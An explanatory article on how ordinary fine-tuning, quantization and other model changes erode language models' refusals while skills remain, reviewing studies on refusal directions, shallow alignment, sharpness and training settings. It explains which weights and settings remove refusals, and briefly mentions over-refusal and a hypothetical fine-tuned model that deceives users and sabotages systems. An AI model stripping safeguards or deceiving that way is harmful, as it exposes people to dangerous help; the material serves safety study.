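# How deployed language models lose their safeguards while keeping their capabilities

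## What does it mean for a model to lose its safeguards and keep its capabilities?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Most companies that build these models also train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or malware. Engineers can accidentally undo that training when they adapt a model to a new task or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The new version then answers requests that the old one declined, while its scores on useful work hold steady or rise. Researchers have known of the problem since 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues) reported that it can happen even with harmless training data.

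A safeguard is anything that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. A model can lose its safeguards partly or almost entirely. One that declined nearly every harmful request may later decline only most of them, half of them, or hardly any.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model acquires its knowledge and its refusals at different stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another, until it predicts the examples well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned chemistry, law and programming, along with much that nobody would want it to share. Learning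 to predict text does not teach it to refuse requests consistently.

That habit comes from post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Some of the training examples are harmful requests that the model should decline. The model learns to refuse such requests, and this behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

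Training a model to decline a question does not remove the answer from the model. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, concluded from their experiments that further training had uncovered bad behaviour already present in the models they tested and had added none. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, which leaves the model with less hazardous knowledge to withhold, but filtering at that scale is expensive and error-prone.

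Filters around the model are separate software, not part of its weights. They read what users send, or what the model writes back, and block what looks dangerous. Retraining the model doesn't change the filter, so a product with a good filter may keep blocking harmful answers after the model has stopped refusing. Someone who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere gets the model's trained refusals but not the filters. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies to such a model after release. This is true of the developer's mitigations, but whoever runs a copy can add their own filter.

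### Five ordinary changes

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. A derivative model is a model made from another model, and engineers commonly make one in five ways.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that suits the model to a task. When the data contain nothing harmful, it is benign fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, every weight can move. The procedure looks for the change Δθ to the existing weights θ that minimises

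−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where aᵢ is the answer the team wants in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and sᵢ is the standing instruction that precedes it. In words, training makes the wanted answers as probable as possible. The formula has no term for refusals, so the procedure gives no weight to keeping them unless the team puts some into the data.

A variant that takes less compute freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small set of weight changes that an engineer can load onto the model or remove. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Adapter stacking means loading two or more adapters onto the same frozen model at once, say one for medical vocabulary and another for a company's house style.

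Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is roughly the difference between needing a large graphics card and running on a laptop. The rounding shifts each weight slightly from its trained value.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, without using the teacher's weights. The teacher is usually larger and more capable. Merging combines the weights of several models into one by arithmetic, most simply by averaging them, without any training.

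People mostly modify models for ordinary practical reasons. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that developers turn to fine-tuning when a general model performs poorly in their own domain. One wanted a model that worked with Korean data, and another wanted one that could read handwriting. The same developers ran into the limits of their hardware, which quantization can help with. *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that quantized models may also be easier to share. Distillation can require little data, with some researchers getting strong results from as few as 1,000 teacher outputs, and merging requires no training at all. Customers of closed models fine-tune them too. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon had offered fine-tuning to customers or announced plans to, according to Henderson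 and colleagues.

These changes also accumulate across generations of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the parentage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them, thirteen quantizations and five fine-tunes, were made directly from IBM's model, and all the rest descended from two of those fine-tunes.

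The people making derivatives are often neither the developer nor the final user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a fivefold rise in quantization, along with a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. For example, people had downloaded the merged models in *Darwin Family* (2026) more than 96,000 times by 22 April 2026, and about two thirds of those downloads were of versions that outsiders had repackaged, mostly by quantizing. Anyone using a repackaged version was running a model that had gone through at least two of the five changes, made by different people.

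### Counting what was lost

To measure refusals, testers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculate the share it answers instead of refusing. This share is the harmful-compliance rate. Many papers call it the attack success rate (ASR), even when the test involves no attack.

The definition of an answer differs between studies. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5 for harm and reported the share that scored 5. Because replies that scored 4 did not count, their "harmfulness rate" is probably lower than the share of replies that were not refusals. Percentages from different studies often can't be soundly compared for this reason, though comparing a model before and after a change within one study is sound.

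The requests on the list have to be harmful, because models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a stuck process because of the word "kill". Over-refusal irritates users, and teams reasonably try to train it away. But a team that knows only that refusals have fallen can't tell whether it has reduced over-refusal or broken the safeguard. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to curb excessive refusals and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems, which is a broader failure than lost refusals.

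Suppose a company has a model that refuses 98 of 100 harmful test requests and scores 70% on the company's task, sorting insurance claims. After the company fine-tunes it on old claims, the model scores 74% on the task but refuses only 60 of the same 100 requests.

The refusal rate has fallen by 38 percentage points, and the harmful-compliance rate has risen from 2% to 40%. Out of 1,000 requests like these, the old version would answer about 20 and the new one about 400. But the figure on the team's dashboard has risen by four points, so a team that looked only at that figure would release the new version.

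Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, an audit of 51 pairings of model and quantization format, gives a rule for picking out such cases. Let Δq be the change in the quality score and Δr the change in the refusal rate on harmful requests, both in percentage points, counting from the original to the changed model. The changed model is a hidden-danger case when

Δq ≥ −2 and Δr ≤ −10.

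Kadadekar's requirement that quality "stays within 2 percentage points of baseline" is applied only as a lower limit, though the wording suggests a limit in both directions. A model whose quality improves by eight points still qualifies, and it should, because the improvement makes approval more likely. The insurance model qualifies easily, with Δq = +4 and Δr = −38. The rule is meant to exclude models that get worse at everything, because an ordinary quality check would already catch them.

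The cutoffs are practical tolerances, and they work less well for cases near the boundary. A model that drops from 98 refusals to 89 doesn't count as having lost its safeguards, because the drop is only nine points, but it now answers more than five times as many harmful requests as before. Small test lists add uncertainty. With 100 requests, a measured drop of ten points has a margin of error of six or seven points either way, so testing the same model on a new list could change its classification. That margin is too small to change the classification of a model with a drop of 38 points.

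### The threat model

Security engineers use a threat model to set out what needs protecting, what could remove the protection, who would cause that and who could then take advantage. Here, the aim is to protect the model's refusal of harmful requests, and through it the people a harmful answer could hurt. A change to the weights after the last safety test could remove that refusal.

The person who changes a model usually does not intend to weaken its safeguards. It might be the insurance team above, or a volunteer who shrinks a popular model so that others can run it at home. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *threat source* covers human error and technical failure as well as malice. Tse and colleagues likewise list "unintended degradation of safety mechanisms" as an accident risk and tampering as misuse. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026)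 describes the failures as documented and reproducible even when the data are harmless and the developer has no hostile aim. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) includes hardware faults and random noise in the weights among the disturbances that may be enough, so safeguards might be lost without anyone deciding to change the model. When the removal is deliberate, by contrast, someone sets out to eliminate the model's refusals and knows that they are gone.

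An operator who accidentally removes a model's safeguards still believes they are there. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a study chatbot for high-school students. The company trusts the original developer's safety work and takes no precautions of its own, and the model's refusals weaken unnoticed. Before release, the company will probably run a regression test, a fixed set of checks that a change hasn't broken anything. If those checks cover only algebra and history, they will pass. After release, most students ask about algebra and history too, so daily use doesn't reveal the fault either. A probe set, a fixed set of test requests sent to the running model at intervals, would reveal it if some of the requests are harmful.

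The original developer's tests don't show whether a modified model has kept its safeguards, because they were run on a different checkpoint. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that deployed models differ more from the evaluated model with each generation of derivatives. Its evidence comes mainly from cases where people removed safeguards deliberately, but the argument also applies when safeguards are lost by accident.

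When a model loses its safeguards by accident, anyone who can type into the product can take advantage. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users, who cannot alter a model and must rely on published tricks to get round its refusals, to well-resourced groups that can retrain one. Accidental loss helps ordinary users most, since they no longer need the tricks. It also affects people who are not misusers, such as a student who asks the study chatbot a sincere question and gets an answer that no school would allow. When the altered model is on a public site, everyone who downloads it gets the same weakened refusals, including people who build other models from it.

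## Why can refusals disappear while skills remain?

Fine-tuning a model on insurance claims doesn't train it to keep its refusals, its chemistry or its French, yet it usually keeps most of its chemistry and French. Something must make refusals easier to lose than the rest of what the model has learned. Researchers have been proposing explanations since 2024, but nearly all of them are for fine-tuning and may not apply to the other four changes.

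### The first few words

A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, the model tends to keep refusing, because in ordinary English people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked.

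Base models have had no refusal training, but in one test they rarely gave harmful answers when their replies began with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

They also compared the probabilities that a chat model and its base version assign to each token of a harmful answer. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. A little algebra shows how training can stop there. Split a harmful answer to request x into its first token h₁ and the remainder:

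p(answer | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(remainder | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. Training can bring this product to zero by making the first probability zero, even if the second stays at 1. Little in standard training lowers the second. Human writers don't produce examples that start explaining how to build a bomb and then apologise. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later tokens that a rater could penalise.

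Harmless data can disturb those opening tokens too. Chat training gives high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task datasets often go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning on such data therefore makes large corrections to the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggested that these also disrupt refusal openings. The timing is consistent with this explanation. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps, but reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

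In a further test, researchers kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning, and most refusals survived. But they had also used smaller updates for the first ten training steps, and a supplementary experiment tested the two measures separately. On the Samsum dataset, smaller early updates alone kept compliance with harmful requests at 3.8%, while the token constraint alone let it reach 23.1%. On a dataset of database queries, either measure was enough to preserve most refusals. These results are stronger evidence that large early updates cause the damage than that the damage is concentrated in the opening tokens.

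Better support comes from a model trained to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer. It lost almost no refusals on Samsum, although the extra refusal training may have helped in other ways. How shallow the safeguards are also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as DPO, and the advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens.

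### One direction and a few weights

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept can correspond to a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each model depended on one direction. Strengthening that direction made a Gemma model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

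Without that direction, the models answered harmful requests and kept nearly all their skills. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.4 on school mathematics. It had a larger drop of 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, subjects on which models tend to be cautious.

Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by showing that a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it. The number of directions is also in dispute. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal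 and over-refusal.

Refusals seem to depend on a small share of a model's weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced them to about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models. When they disabled those weights, the smaller model answered nearly every harmful request, but its average score on six general tests, previously 58%, stayed above 50%.

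Fine-tuning can break refusals even when the weights that matter most for safety are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze those weights and then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. With 100 examples and nothing frozen, 94% of replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. With two thirds of the weights frozen, the figure was still 89%. They concluded that fine-tuning may create new routes around the original mechanism.

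In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that refusals have a region of their own. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or harmful answers and examined how the weights changed. Safety training had moved the weights most in certain directions, and changes along those directions strongly increased both mathematical skill and harmfulness. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data and removed those directions from the update, mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together.

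This can be reconciled with the earlier results. A model may need a small set of weights to refuse, so that disabling them stops the refusals. But training might still do damage by changing other weights, and protecting the small set from changes might hurt performance on the new task.

### Sharpness near the output

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account so far. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training on about 10,000 harmful prompts, until neither gave a harmful answer to any test request. Then they fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples. They argue that the fine-tuned models still register harmful requests as harmful, but that the last stage of the network, which they call output routing, no longer turns this into a refusal.

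Their main tool is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights. Take a harmful prompt xᵢ and a refusal yᵢ. The gradient

gᵢ = ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

lists how fast the log-probability of that refusal changes as each weight changes. Averaging over N prompts gives the matrix

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

If the weights move a short distance α in a unit direction v, the model's behaviour on those prompts shifts by roughly ½α²vᵀFv. The largest possible value of vᵀFv is the top eigenvalue of F, which Guo and colleagues call the sharpness. When sharpness is high, a tiny step in at least one direction changes the behaviour a great deal. The team computed the sharpness separately for each block of weights, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers.

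Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. In the Llama model before its extra refusal training, the largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 0.271 for science questions. About half of the measured sensitivity for refusals therefore lay along a single direction in each block. The extra training lowered the sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers.

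After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became even flatter. But in the weights that produce the final layer's output, sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and only 1.2 for the science questions. The effect of a step grows with the square of its length, so a step about 3.3 times shorter would now do the same damage to refusals.

The rise may be as much a result of weakened refusals as a cause of them. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 99% to 96.7%, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.033. The Fisher matrix uses the square of this gradient, which grows about elevenfold. A model only slightly less certain to refuse would therefore look much sharper. The same arithmetic may explain part of the earlier hundredfold fall, since Guo and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from the data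 they had used for refusal training.

This objection doesn't explain where sharpness rose. Less certain refusals should increase sharpness in every layer, but it fell in the middle layers. So the evidence that something specific happens near the output is stronger than the evidence that sharpness causes the loss of safeguards. High sharpness alone doesn't make a model unsafe. The original Llama was sharper than its retrained version in almost every layer, yet it gave harmful answers to only 6.2% of the test requests.

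### Reading the answer layer by layer

Guo and colleagues then looked at what the fine-tuned model computes when it meets a harmful prompt. Each layer adds its result to a running state:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (what layer l + 1 computes)

After the last layer, the model converts this state into logits, one score for each possible next token. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. A technique called the logit lens applies this final conversion early, to the state after each layer, and so gives a rough picture of the answer as it forms. The researchers listed typical refusal tokens and typical compliance tokens, and at the first position of the reply they calculated

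margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit

In the model that refused, the refusal score rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal remained and its score still rose, but the compliance score began rising earlier and ended higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

As few as ten refusal examples brought the refusals back, which supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the safety-related representations seem intact because beginning the reply with "I'm sorry" greatly reduced harmful answers without any retraining. But the base models that Qi and colleagues tested responded to an apology in the same way, and they had no refusal training.

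Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe more thorough damage, in which the refusal signal itself decays. As they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts activated the refusal directions less and less, and the directions rotated away from their original positions. However, they used ten harmful examples, which train a model directly to comply. Harmless data may cause milder damage, but nobody has yet run both analyses on the same model and data.

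To get causal evidence, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through both models, copied the state after one layer of the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned model finish. They scored each patch as

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

An effect of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of it, and the reverse patch made the refusing model favour compliance. The paper concludes that the final layer is the dominant cause of the change.

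The final-layer patch restored 96.9% of the margin, but this is weak evidence about where the change arose, because the design of the test almost guarantees such a result. The state after the last layer is the running sum of everything the model has computed, and only a rescaling and the conversion to logits come after it. Copying that state across therefore amounts to copying the other model's choice of next token. Even if fine-tuning had done all its damage in the fifth layer, the patch would still have restored nearly the whole margin.

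Patching earlier layers is more informative. It restored less of the margin, which suggests that later layers of the fine-tuned model undo some of the repair. But even this comparison favors the later layers, because each patch changed only one position in the text. After an early patch, the remaining layers still use the fine-tuned model's own states for the rest of the prompt. A stronger test would transplant the weights of one layer at a time and see which transplant restores the refusals.

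### How one small shift can flip every refusal

A model can keep its refusal signal and still comply with harmful requests. Suppose, using invented logits, that refusal scores 12 and compliance scores 10 on every harmful request. Fine-tuning then adds 3 to the score of whichever response the model would otherwise have rejected. On these requests, that raises compliance to 13, so the model complies even though refusal still scores 12.

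| Request | Trained answer | Rival answer | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful request | Refuse: 12 | Comply: 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Capital of France | Paris: 18 | Lyon: 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Difficult algebra problem | Correct: 11 | Wrong: 10 | 1 | −2 |

If the model always picks the option with the highest score, it switches from refusing every harmful request to answering every one, even though the refusal score is unchanged. If it instead picks at random according to the probabilities, and can only refuse or answer, its chance of refusing drops from 88% to 27%. Its chance of answering "Paris" stays above 99%.

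A shared shift is plausible for refusals because the model refuses requests about bombs, fraud and malware with the same few opening words. Any change that makes it more likely to start answering immediately therefore affects all these refusals. Correct answers to factual questions have less in common, so one shift is less likely to affect them all. In a real model, the margins vary between requests, and those with margins above 3 would still be refused, so the loss would be partial.

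The example also shows why the loss can be sudden. With a margin of 2, a shift of 1.9 removes no refusals, but a shift of 2.1 removes them all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples. They tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful answers would take them. An automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while this movement was fastest, then fell below 1 after it had slowed.

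Models can also lose skills with narrow margins, as the algebra row shows, and in the experiments by Guo and colleagues they lost many. After retraining on the 100 harmless examples, the Llama model fell from 63.1% to 47.2% on MMLU, and the Qwen model fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. Neither would count as a hidden-danger case on that exam, because both scores dropped by more than two points. But the same Qwen model went from 85.6% to 85.9% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, so a team that checked only reading would have missed the decline.

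### Conflicting gradients

A rival explanation puts the blame on particular training examples. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and a few harmless-looking ones may push against refusal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes that such outliers do a disproportionate share of the damage. In symbols, let L_task measure error on the new task and L_ref measure error on refusals. One training step of size η changes the refusal error by about

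ΔL_ref ≈ −η ∇L_ref · ∇L_task

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the refusal error grows. This is called gradient conflict. It is not the only way refusals are lost, so leaving out the conflicting examples may not be enough to protect them.

Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and models fine-tuned on them still answered more than half of the harmful requests. With one of the methods, the loss of refusals was consistently smaller than with random examples, so conflict seems to affect how much a model loses, though it isn't necessary for the loss.

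*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a reason why choosing low-conflict data might fail. A training path can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. After training time t, the weights have moved about ½γt² into the sensitive directions, where γ measures how strongly the path bends. Damage is proportional to the sharpness λ times the square of that distance, so it grows as λγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 under direct conflict, which moves the weights in proportion to t.

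The derivation holds only early in training and assumes the model starts with ideal refusal behaviour. It predicts that refusals disappear slowly at first and then rapidly, which resembles what Wang and colleagues saw. It fits the Samsum run less well, because most of the damage there came within ten steps.

The same paper tests a score for how much of a weight change falls in the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning of two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the score separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones. But the damaging datasets it identified contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful answers. It did not clearly flag the one damaging dataset made of ordinary Alpaca instructions, the case that matters most for accidental loss. It also failed to track harm in LoRA training. A team can calculate the score only after fine-tuning,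 because it requires the finished weight change.

### What no account yet predicts

Nobody can yet predict from a model, a dataset and the training settings how many refusals will be lost. Training on the Samsum summaries raised Llama-2's harmful-compliance rate by more than 20 points but barely changed Gemma's, which went from 1.8% to 2.0%. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma with a learning rate a quarter as large, so the difference may come from the model, the learning rate or both.

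The accounts also differ in whether they could explain lost refusals outside fine-tuning. Gradient conflict can't explain a loss caused by quantization, because simple rounding involves no training examples. Narrow margins could, since any change to the weights might switch a model from refusing to complying when the two are nearly balanced. This is an inference from the mechanism, so it has to be checked against measurements on quantized models.

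Most of this evidence comes from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Arditi and colleagues studied models of up to 72 billion, but they examined where refusal is located in a finished model, not how fine-tuning weakens it. Guo and colleagues say their routing account is untested on the largest models. They also leave open whether it holds for models that learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, since they trained their own models to refuse using only supervised examples and DPO.

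## How does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Qi and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in 2023 on Meta's open Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, the public set of everyday instructions, and on Dolly, a similar set from Databricks. They also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Each run made one pass through its dataset. For Llama-2 they followed Meta's recommended settings, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service let them choose only the number of passes.

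Harmful compliance rose in all five runs.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each figure is the share of 330 harmful requests that drew a reply with GPT-4's highest harm rating. A model's starting rate varies slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own standing instruction. The researchers used the same instruction before and after training, so the instruction can't explain the rise.

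In every run, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered these subjects less well, though they also thought the pretraining data might be responsible.

They reported that their fine-tuned models stayed competent at ordinary tasks, but their main results do not include a capability score alongside each harmful-compliance rate. Identifying a hidden-danger case requires both numbers for the same model.

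### Refusals and skills in the same model

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either changing all the weights or training a LoRA adapter. They measured both harmful compliance and skills. They tested compliance with the requests that Qi and colleagues had collected, and skills with the MMLU exam, the BoolQ reading test and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

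| Model | Training | Examples | Harmful compliance | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Full | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0 | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Full | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0 | 72.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Adapter | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Adapter | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3 | 86.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 0 | 7.3% | 74.3 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
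| Qwen 2.5 | Full | 100 | 63.6% | 69.7 | 85.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Full | 5,000 | 57.9% | 50.6 | 77.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Adapter | 100 | 4.5% | 74.2 | 86.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Adapter | 5,000 | 9.1% | 71.7 | 86.6 | 79.3 |

The most dramatic rise, from 6.2% to 75.4%, came after full training on 100 everyday instructions. But that Llama model also lost 13.6 points on MMLU, and a company that ran any general exam would probably have noticed the drop. After 5,000 examples, it scored 28.0 on MMLU, close to the 25 or so that guessing earns on a four-option exam. Some of the lost refusals in these runs may be part of general damage to the model.

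The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is a clearer case. Harmful compliance rose by 38.6 points while MMLU fell by 3.3 and BoolQ rose by 2.5, so a general decline in capability can't explain much of the change. However, the model also lost six points on ARC-Easy, and its MMLU drop narrowly exceeds Kadadekar's two-point tolerance for a hidden-danger case. The same training raised Qwen's harmful compliance only slightly, from 7.3% to 9.1%.

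The strictest case is the version of Llama with extra refusal training on about 10,000 harmful prompts. After adapter training on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 31.2%. Its scores on all three capability tests also rose, with MMLU going from 63.1 to 63.2, BoolQ from 84.7 to 85.2 and ARC-Easy from 72.5 to 74.4. However, the extra refusal training had lowered MMLU and ARC-Easy, so the Alpaca data may have been repairing that damage while also weakening refusals.

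Another version, which had extra refusal training on only 256 examples, went from complying with 0% of harmful requests to 24.5% after adapter training on just 100 harmless examples. All three of its skill scores rose. Meta's original model became slightly less compliant after training with the same adapter settings and amount of data. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well the refusals will last.

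Guo and colleagues tested whether models easily lose anything they have learned recently, not only refusals. They taught Qwen and Llama facts from news articles, then fully fine-tuned both models on 100 Alpaca examples. Qwen's score on the news facts rose from 32.1 to 39.4 after the teaching and fell only to 37.9 after the fine-tuning, so it kept most of what it had learned. Llama's score rose only slightly, from 44.6 to 46.2, and then fell to 39.8. The Qwen result suggests that refusals are unusually fragile, for reasons discussed in the previous section, but the Llama result is less clear.

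The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, the original Llama gave safe replies to 44.8%. Extra refusal training on the 10,000 prompts raised this to 90.5%, and full training on 100 harmless examples then lowered it to 47.0%, close to where it started. But on the requests from Qi and colleagues, the same model's harmful compliance was 59.6%, compared with 6.2% for Meta's original.

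### Learning rate, batch size and adapters

Fine-tuning proceeds in updates. In its simplest form, each update takes a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights:

θ ← θ − η × (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i, and η is the learning rate. A higher learning rate moves the weights further in each update. Training for E passes through N examples in batches of B takes about E × N / B updates. Smaller batches therefore mean more updates, and each update is more erratic because it averages fewer examples. Engineers who lack the memory for large batches can use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before updating the weights once.

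Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches generally led to more harmful answers. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that poor training settings cause much of the damage that others had blamed on harmless data. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, 16.0% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of passes over the data cut this to 4.6%.

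A model trained very gently may keep its refusals because it has learned nothing. To address this, Kim and colleagues gave the slower runs extra passes through the data. The models scored about as well as before on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which another language model grades the answers. The study's main measure of safety is weaker. It counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, but a model can apologise and then help anyway, or help harmlessly without apologising.

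Their result makes the full-training figures from Guo and colleagues look less typical. Those runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, two and a half times the rate Meta recommended for Llama-2, and batches of 20 instead of 128. Five passes through 100 examples came to only 25 updates, but these brought Llama 3.1 to 75.4%. Qi and colleagues made roughly 400 gentler updates to Llama-2 on Alpaca and reached 16.1%. The comparison is loose because the models and judges differ, but it fits the earlier finding that small updates at the start of training protect most refusals. The steep drop in MMLU also suggests that the 25 updates were harsh.

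Adapters limit the change in a different way. For each weight matrix it modifies, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

to the frozen weights. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training can adjust about 16.8 million numbers separately. An adapter of rank 32, the size that Guo and colleagues used, has about 262,000. The weights can still move a long way, but in far fewer directions.

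This restriction gave strong protection with 100 examples but much less with 5,000, where Llama's harmful compliance reached 44.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes accumulate until the restriction no longer helps. But they kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so the larger dataset also raised the number of updates from about 20 to nearly 800. The experiment can't show whether the variety of the data or the number of updates weakened the protection.

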